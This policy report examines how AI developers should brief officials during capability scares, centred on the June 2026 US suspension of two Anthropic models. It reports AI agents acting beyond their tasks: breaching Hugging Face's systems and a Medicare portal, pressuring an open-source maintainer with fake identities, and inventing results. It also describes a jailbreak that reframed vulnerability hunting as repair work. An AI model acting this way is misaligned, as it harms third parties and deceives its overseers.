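# What an AI developer must be able to tell officials within an hour of a capability scare

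## What is a capability scare, and what must officials decide?

A capability scare is a sudden, unconfirmed report that an artificial intelligence (AI) model has, or has already used, a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Officials often have to choose a response before anyone knows whether the report is right, wrong or exaggerated. The developer, the company that trained the model (also called "the lab"), has most of the facts they need. An hour is a planning target for the developer's first answer, not a legal deadline.

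### Models, weights, agents and safeguards

A model is a program that a developer trains by using software to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives useful output. The weights matter in an emergency because anyone who has a copy can run the model. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer controls or rents. Customers send requests over the internet, and the developer can log, limit or refuse them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* that British and American government testers found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking operations.

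Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting outside its task. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and watching accounts for abuse. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to bypass these safeguards. It is narrow if it works on a few requests and universal if it works on nearly all. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and could jailbreak every one, although this took its testers 40 times longer than two years before, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Officials should therefore not be surprised that someone has jailbroken a new model, but they need to know what the model then produced and how easily someone else could repeat the jailbreak.

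An agent is a model with software around it that lets it run commands, use websites, send messages, and work towards a goal with little supervision. This means it can do damage directly, while a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if a person follows it.

### How a scare starts

Some scares begin with a test inside the lab. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* proposes that developers announce beforehand how they will test for dangerous abilities, which results would trigger a heightened response, and what security measures would follow at each threshold. A result above a threshold would then be an alarm agreed in advance, though a crude one. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, benchmarks often miss important abilities, and it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk.

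An outsider, such as a customer, an academic or a rival firm, may also report a jailbreak. At first, the outsider has evidence that the developer has not seen. Reports of a safeguard bypass seem to have led the US government to suspend two Anthropic models in June 2026.

The most striking cases that summer involved agents acting outside their task. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Soon afterwards the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber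 testing* that the agents, running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code.

Theft of the weights would be a different emergency, because the thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, logs or off switch. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses theft by a foreign actor as one of three hypothetical scenarios for testing the US government's readiness, alongside loss of control and a jailbreak that helps users develop biological weapons.

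In one well-documented case of real-world misuse, Anthropic detected a campaign in September 2025 that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators deceived Anthropic's coding agent into treating the work as defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the agent also overstated its findings and invented results, which forced the attackers to check its work by hand. Because agents can report false results, an agent's log of a successful break-in is weak evidence that one took place.

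Finally, a scare may start as a rumour, such as a viral post, a leak or a headline, with no test behind it. Developers have made rumours harder to dismiss. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that labs under heavy financial pressure mix product announcements with alarming statements about what the products can do. An official who hears that a new model is dangerous may well have heard something similar from its maker.

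### Control incidents and near-misses

In October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance with formal definitions for the cases that involve agents. The guidance, like other federal texts now, uses "super intelligence", or SI, for ordinary AI systems as well as hypothetical ones. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

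Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a control incident has three elements:

- One or more agents take significant actions.
- The actions are "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take them.
- The actions compromise limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator imposed to define the task or to keep humans in oversight.

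The event may happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to. An agent that makes unauthorised payments without hacking anything causes only a control incident.

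The federal definition covers an action that broke a limit, even an unstated one, if it was "uninstructed", meaning that nobody directed that particular action. Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the OpenAI models had "gone rogue", since people had turned down the safeguards and isolated the test environment badly, and the models were pursuing the goal they had been given. That seems a fair account of who was at fault, but it doesn't take the event outside the definition. The agencies treat actions that result from an adversary's planted instructions as instructed, so on the natural reading, a person who jailbreaks a model into writing attack code has not caused a control incident.

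California has a separate term, "critical safety incident". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), it includes the materialisation of a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. Both criteria apply only after harm has occurred, whereas a capability scare is mostly about possible harm.

### What officials can do in the first hours

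Officials have roughly five options, and they can combine them.

| Action | What it involves | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Officials hold off until more facts arrive | They can act later, but cannot undo harm that happens meanwhile |
| Ask for data | The developer or the outsider hands over logs, test results or transcripts | Almost fully; the main cost is the time of the people investigating |
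| Warn possible victims | Officials tell the makers or users of exposed software to fix it or watch it | Partly; a correction can follow, but a detailed warning may already have helped attackers |
| Ask for restricted access | The developer agrees to limit the model, or one function of it, to vetted users | Largely, if the developer has built the controls to do it |
| Order a suspension | Officials use legal powers to cut off some or all users | In law, yes; lost work and lost trust come back slowly or not at all |

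Restricting a model can in practice mean suspending it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models for everyone because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality. Lifting an order also does not restore what was there before. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI models with satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it. The possibility of denial was enough for Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

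Preparation makes some actions easier to reverse. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes "circuit-breakers", which people install in advance and can reset quickly, like the automatic halts on a stock exchange, from escalating measures, which somebody must authorise and then keep in force until checks are complete. For example, an automated kill switch for one agent is a circuit-breaker, while shutting down a network is an escalating measure. However, lifting a restriction before anyone has removed the underlying threat brings back the original danger. Gruetzemacher's framework is for catastrophes and deliberately leaves out detection and verification, which take up nearly all of the first hour of a scare, so this distinction applies to that hour better than the rest of the framework does.

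### False alarms and misses

Officials can make two kinds of error, a false alarm, which is acting on a hazard that does not exist, or a miss, which is failing to act on a real one. Without better evidence, reducing the rate of one usually increases the rate of the other.

A standard piece of decision theory shows how the trade works. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is real, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

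*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a miss would do 100 units of harm. A quiet warning to software makers that would do 1 unit of harm if mistaken is worth giving once *p* passes about 1 per cent. A suspension that would do 50 units of harm if mistaken is justified only if *p* is above 33 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, officials have enough evidence for the warning but not for the suspension.

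The formula simplifies by assuming that the action prevents all of the harm and that officials must choose now. In practice, a warning may go unread, and waiting an hour might give officials a much better estimate of *p*, though the risk continues during that hour. Still, the formula is a reason to be wary of the question "is it dangerous, yes or no?" Officials need to know whether the evidence is good enough for each step, and a step that is easy to undo requires less evidence.

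### Who holds the facts, and who needs them

The developer of a closed model can look up who used it and for what. It has the results of its pre-release tests, knows how the safeguards work, and can try the outsider's method on the model. Officials mostly can't do these things. *The Closing Window* describes an extreme case in which the government can't see what the labs are doing, and a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before the government knew it existed. Wasil and colleagues proposed remedies in 2024, including regular interviews with lab employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, and auditors inside the companies.

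The US government has since gained a partial view of what advanced models can do. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing their hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in that testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies take part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials may therefore have their own test results for the model in question, or none. People outside the developer sometimes hold the decisive evidence. A hacked company has its own network records, and in the British case the government's testers saw the behaviour first.

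Eight bodies are likely to matter:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), at the US standards institute NIST, is industry's primary federal contact for model testing and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page.
- The Super Intelligence Security Center is the NSA's AI security centre and, as NSA (2026) announced, a co-author of the October guidance.
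- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.
- The Commerce Department, the parent of NIST, also runs the export controls behind the June suspension.
- The White House Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal AI work under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).
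- California's Office of Emergency Services takes confidential reports of critical safety incidents through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.
- The UK AI Security Institute studies and tests advanced models from within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

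CAISI, the body with the clearest mandate to talk to developers, is small. It has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by ABC News (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A developer who briefs CAISI may therefore in effect be briefing the White House.

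### A worked case

In this fictional case, a partner company sends a lab and federal officials the same message at 14:00 on a Friday, saying that its testers have jailbroken a model the lab released that Tuesday. The testers asked the model for code to attack 20 test programs, and it produced working code for 3 of them. The officials ask the lab to advise them by 15:00.

The officials read the message at the same time as the lab, so the lab has no head start. The formal definitions don't help much either. The testers directed the model, so this is probably neither a control incident nor a near-miss in the federal sense, and there is no mention in the message of an injury or catastrophe of the kind California's term covers. The officials still have all five options. They cannot tell from the message whether the three programs resemble anything in real use, whether an older or free model could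 have done the same, or whether anyone besides the testers has found the jailbreak in the three days since release.

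## What happened when Washington suspended two Anthropic models in June 2026?

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that night. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, and Amazon's chief executive had told officials about it the day before the order. Public access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

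The case is useful because officials acted within about a day of a warning. But it is difficult to use as evidence because most accounts of that Friday come from the company, officials, or unnamed people close to one or the other, and they conflict on when the talks began and whether Anthropic refused to act.

### Relations before the launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 for general use with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

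Anthropic had given an earlier Mythos model to Glasswing partners in April, and the partner list had already caused trouble. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post story in which the government approved 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Post's story was anonymously sourced, and Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* cautions that the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) has a similar account from the White House, in which officials first threatened export controls a couple of weeks before imposing them. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had cut off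 the telecoms firm without any such threat.

The two sides also disagreed about the launch. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government a model before release. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the order, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5.

### The warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic launched both models on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week when its researchers found a way past the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, so Anthropic probably knew of the finding before the government did, although the public accounts don't give the day or hour.

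On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other labs. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a different version from Politico, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model.

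It is less certain when officials got anything in writing. According to *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. If so, officials had the report for less than a day before they acted on it.

### Friday 12 June

Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday and told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of a national security concern about Fable 5, and that it gave the company a 90-minute deadline.

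Accounts differ on when those 90 minutes ran. Herrera and Nolan put the deadline before the formal order, so the period would have started by about 3:50 pm if Anthropic got the full time. The law firm Spencer Fane describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed for complying with the order, which would put the end at about 6:50 pm. According to Nolan, officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and that the controls were a last resort. Both sides could be right if the calls had gone on for some time before anyone set a deadline.

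On those calls Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other available models. The officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives a US official's account of the end of the day. At President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei to say that the problem needed a fast solution and that a letter was on its way. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Amodei called back that night after realising that the models would in effect have to come offline, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Anthropic had taken both models down by 10 pm.

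### Why an order about foreign nationals shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, but it did not order the company to switch them off. Under the "deemed export" rule, US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The order therefore covered a Canadian engineer in Seattle as well as a customer in Toronto, including Anthropic's own foreign staff.

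The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it. Anthropic could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have left foreigners in the United States with access, so the only sure way to comply that evening was to cut off every user.

The legal theory was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no code was transferred. Commerce imposed the order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a single company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking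 equipment to particular buyers in China, but never on this scale. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one.

Two weeks after the order, Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees. So, at least by then, he would accept a list of approved organisations in place of nationality checks. Anthropic already had such a list for Mythos 5 but nothing comparable for Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Still, given what Lutnick told Amodei about the goal, a quick way to check passports probably would not have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June.

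### Who held what evidence

Neither side disputed that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but the two sides disagreed about what that meant. Nobody is known to have shown them both all the relevant evidence that day.

| Holder | Evidence | Form | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its researchers' method and results | Written report | By 11 June |
| US officials | Amazon's warning | Spoken, with the report reportedly following that night | 11 June |
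| US officials | Their own tests of the models | Unpublished | Date not public |
| Anthropic | A report that it believed was the basis of the order, and a demonstration of the technique | Written report; form of the demonstration not public | By the night of 12 June |
| Anthropic | The government's account of the problem | Spoken | 12 June |
| Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert | Amazon's paper, which Anthropic shared privately | Written | By 15 June |

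Anthropic complained on Friday night that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" and that the letter contained no specifics. Reports from journalists who saw copies of the letter mostly support this. A Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, although he cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use. A Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), says that he gave this risk as his reason, with China and Russia among the countries of concern. Lutnick seems to have named a danger without giving facts to show that it was likely.

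Anthropic did have a written report, but the company wrote only that it *believed* this report was the basis of the order. After an afternoon of calls with cabinet members, it was apparently still inferring which document they meant.

The timing of the government's own tests is important but unclear. The US official told Axios that the government ran them once it was clear the issue needed addressing, which could mean Friday morning or the following week. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as the federal testing centre was then called. He did not say when it had tested Fable 5 or what it had found.

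### The case that the jailbreak was minor

Anthropic said that the technique had found a few minor, previously known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no marginal uplift (added ability beyond what existing tools provide).

Anthropic also said that its own staff, outside firms and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. It said narrow jailbreaks exist for every model on the market, a claim consistent with the AI Security Institute's test results. Anthropic argued that no lab could release anything if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product.

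Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, supported this view in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She believed she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. By her account, the researchers used code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked directly to look for security problems, but complied when the researchers presented the job as routine repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. Moussouris considered all of this ordinary defensive practice and thought any attempt to block it would make the model worse at defending systems.

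More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on Sunday 14 June asking the government to lift the controls. The letter is weaker evidence than that many signatures would normally be, because Moussouris, who also signed, says her colleagues had not read the paper. They could judge how useful such models are for defence and how common jailbreaks are, but not what Amazon had found.

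Anthropic's first statement was also incomplete. It described the technique as a way to identify flaws, and the company did not add until 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic turned out to have a good answer on that point, but an official who had read Amazon's report and then the Friday statement could reasonably have wondered why the company had left out the most alarming part.

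### The case for acting

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's version on X that weekend. According to Nolan's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the government asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, so the government reluctantly issued the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes Sacks's complaint that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that this was "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic said the company never refused to resolve it.

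A reasonable technical argument underlies the complaints about attitude. Anthropic had repeatedly said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public. Fable 5 was a model of that class with safeguards added, and testers got past one of them within three days of the launch. Kahn (2026) reports that Moussouris herself found the bypass easy. The Amazon researchers' results show only the minimum that the bypass could yield. Anthropic could show that weaker models matched those results, but officials still would not know what Fable 5 might produce for someone who used the same trick and asked for more. An administration official told Axios, as Nolan relays, that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they had not reached Mythos's level of ability.

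The two sides mostly disagreed about *M*, which in the rule for weighing a false alarm against a miss is the harm that would follow from doing nothing. The officials considered the underlying model, while Anthropic considered the outputs in the report. Both are fair to ask about, but the officials' case lacks a public example of the technique unlocking something that other models could not do.

Some of the officials' reasons had little to do with the jailbreak. Albergotti's source said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group, or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access during the talks about the jailbreak and the controls. On the Friday night, an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) spoke of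 first hardening the government's own national security apparatus, which could happen within a few weeks. If those were the main concerns, even a perfect account of the jailbreak would not have addressed them.

### How the controls ended

The talks began the next morning or soon after, and the government lifted its restrictions in two stages:

- On Saturday 13 June Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026).
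- On Monday 15 June senior Anthropic technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday, Herrera and Nolan report, the two sides had reached an impasse.
- On 26 June Lutnick exempted the named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He cited "significant progress" in the talks, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed offline.
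- On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

Anthropic's engineers spent much of this time working on a fix. The US official told Axios that the company arrived in Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved everything, and that CAISI and the NSA judged its first changes inadequate. Anthropic then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, now handles the requests it stops. As a result, Fable 5 turns away more harmless coding and debugging work, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

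When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he referred to his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. According to DW's account of a letter that Reuters saw, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The reported terms don't specify how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts again. They mostly cover how Anthropic will behave towards the government, which fits the officials' complaint that the company had not taken them seriously.

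### What later accounts established

Anthropic published the fullest technical account on 30 June. The company tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried could produce the single exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. It named eight of the models. This is fairly strong evidence that the outputs in the report were not unusual, because outsiders with the same test material could check the results. Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model needed, which would affect how equal the models were.

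Accounts differ on what the government's specialists thought. Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The US official says CAISI and the NSA sent the company back for further fixes. The specialists may have thought that the safeguards were strong overall but that this gap was still worth closing. It is hard to be sure because neither agency has published a statement.

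On balance, the public evidence suggests that this jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers little or nothing new. But nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert whom Anthropic approached. Accounts published up to mid-July include neither Amazon's report nor the government's test results, and the public knows the order of 12 June mainly through reporters who obtained copies. Anyone arguing that the officials were right on the facts, including their defenders in Congress, has almost no public evidence to cite.

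### What a briefing could have answered on the first day

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions, in Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They wanted to know, among other things, when officials first raised the concern with the developer, whether they asked for a voluntary pause, and whether other models had the same ability. Several of their questions only the government could answer. Anthropic was well placed to deal with others on the Friday, and with some that the members did not ask:

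- What exactly did the model produce? Anthropic had the report, but its public answer that night did not mention the exploit code.
- Could older or rival models do the same? Anthropic named one model on the day. The list of eight came 18 days later.
- Does the technique work on anything harder? This was the crux for the officials. Anthropic could say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but neither of its statements describes an attempt to push this technique further.
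- Has anyone else used it? Anthropic was keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so on 12 June it should still have had the records from launch onwards. Neither statement reports a search of them.
- What can the company restrict tonight, short of switching everything off? It might have offered to block a wider range of coding requests for a few days, or to limit Fable 5 to organisations it had already vetted. Whether it offered anything of the kind is part of the dispute over its alleged refusal.

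Some of these answers would have taken days of work without preparation. Others depended on tests Anthropic could have run before launch, or on a search it could have started when Amazon contacted it.

Still, the record does not show that better answers would have changed the decision. Anthropic made its central argument by telephone on Friday, before the models went down, and persuaded no one. The NSA had wanted export controls before Fable 5 was released to the public. Lutnick told Amodei that the aim was to take the models offline, and Trump had personally approved the action, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers use Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

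An offer on Friday afternoon to block the technique, with written test results, might still have delayed the suspension by a weekend. Sacks wrote that weekend that the issue was serious but "should be easily resolved", and the government relented after its specialists examined the safeguards and Anthropic changed them. Such an offer seems more likely to have shortened the suspension than prevented it, but no official has said what would have been enough.

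## How soon must developers report, and why aim for one hour?

The shortest reporting deadline in the AI laws of California and New York is 24 hours, and it applies only when an incident threatens life. In the worked case, where testers have a jailbreak and three pieces of attack code but nobody is hurt, the lab would probably not be legally required to report. It still makes sense to aim for an hour because officials may decide within a day and other industries already report within an hour.

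### The deadlines for AI developers

California's SB 53 covers developers who have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" under the law: injury or death from loss of control, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, and a model deceptively subverting its developer's controls. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 (see New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

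The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets deadlines in days for meeting that requirement.

| Source of the duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Binding; fines on large developers of up to $1 million per violation |
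| California, SB 53 | Such an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Binding |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | New state office, known as DIGIT | Binding from 1 January 2027; fines on large developers of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | Such an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
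| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | EU AI Office | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days | EU AI Office | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | EU AI Office | Same |
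| Federal bills | Dangerous capabilities or behaviour | None in force | None yet | Proposals only |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | "Immediately" | Federal officials | No general federal reporting law behind it |
| OpenAI's own policy | Misbehaviour by its models | 6 or 12 business days; longer for complex cases | The public | Voluntary |

Illinois has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline that also starts in 2027. Fischer and Presta write in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that all three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The thresholds are high. In New York, a catastrophic risk means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report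 Disasters*, 2026).

Even the 24-hour rule is narrow. It applies when a developer discovers that a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk, so the event must already meet the definition of such an incident. A model that could help somebody build a weapon next week doesn't obviously qualify. In California and New York, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, whereas the EU code gives developers five days to report it.

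Deadlines also differ in when they start, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. California's 15 days run from discovery, while New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Under New York's rule, a developer can't delay its report until its investigation is finished.

The federal government has no equivalent. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Older laws cover some cases. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. Several members of Congress want to go further.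 According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), a bill introduced on 25 June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities, which is closer to a capability scare than anything the state laws require them to report.

The White House demand is the broadest and the vaguest. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A few days later the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how labs should alert the government to such events. "Immediately" is hard to comply with if nobody has defined an incident or when the reporting period begins. The demand carries no fine, but a developer would still be unwise to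 ignore it, because the government took two models offline in June, when it also had no reporting law.

OpenAI's targets are for telling the public. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, report that the company will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties will take longer, so OpenAI will be slowest to disclose the incidents that outsiders most need to know about. It can still issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete. The testing organisation Apollo Research has proposed a 24-hour deadline, which is much shorter than most of these rules allow but still too long for the worked case.

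### Three clocks

Delays can occur between an event and its detection, between detection and the notification of officials or victims, and between that notification and public disclosure. The laws mostly regulate the second delay. The cases that came to light in 2026 show how long the other two lasted.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Authorities told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
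| OpenAI models in Hugging Face's systems | July | July | EU AI Office, by mid-October | July |
| Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October |
| Anthropic model's visa applications | May and August | By early October | By early October | Early October |

The Medicare case has the best records, because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to build a timeline in Australian time. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards had been asked to research medical spending. At about 4 or 5 am on 19 June, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. The company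 emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2:42 am on 10 September.

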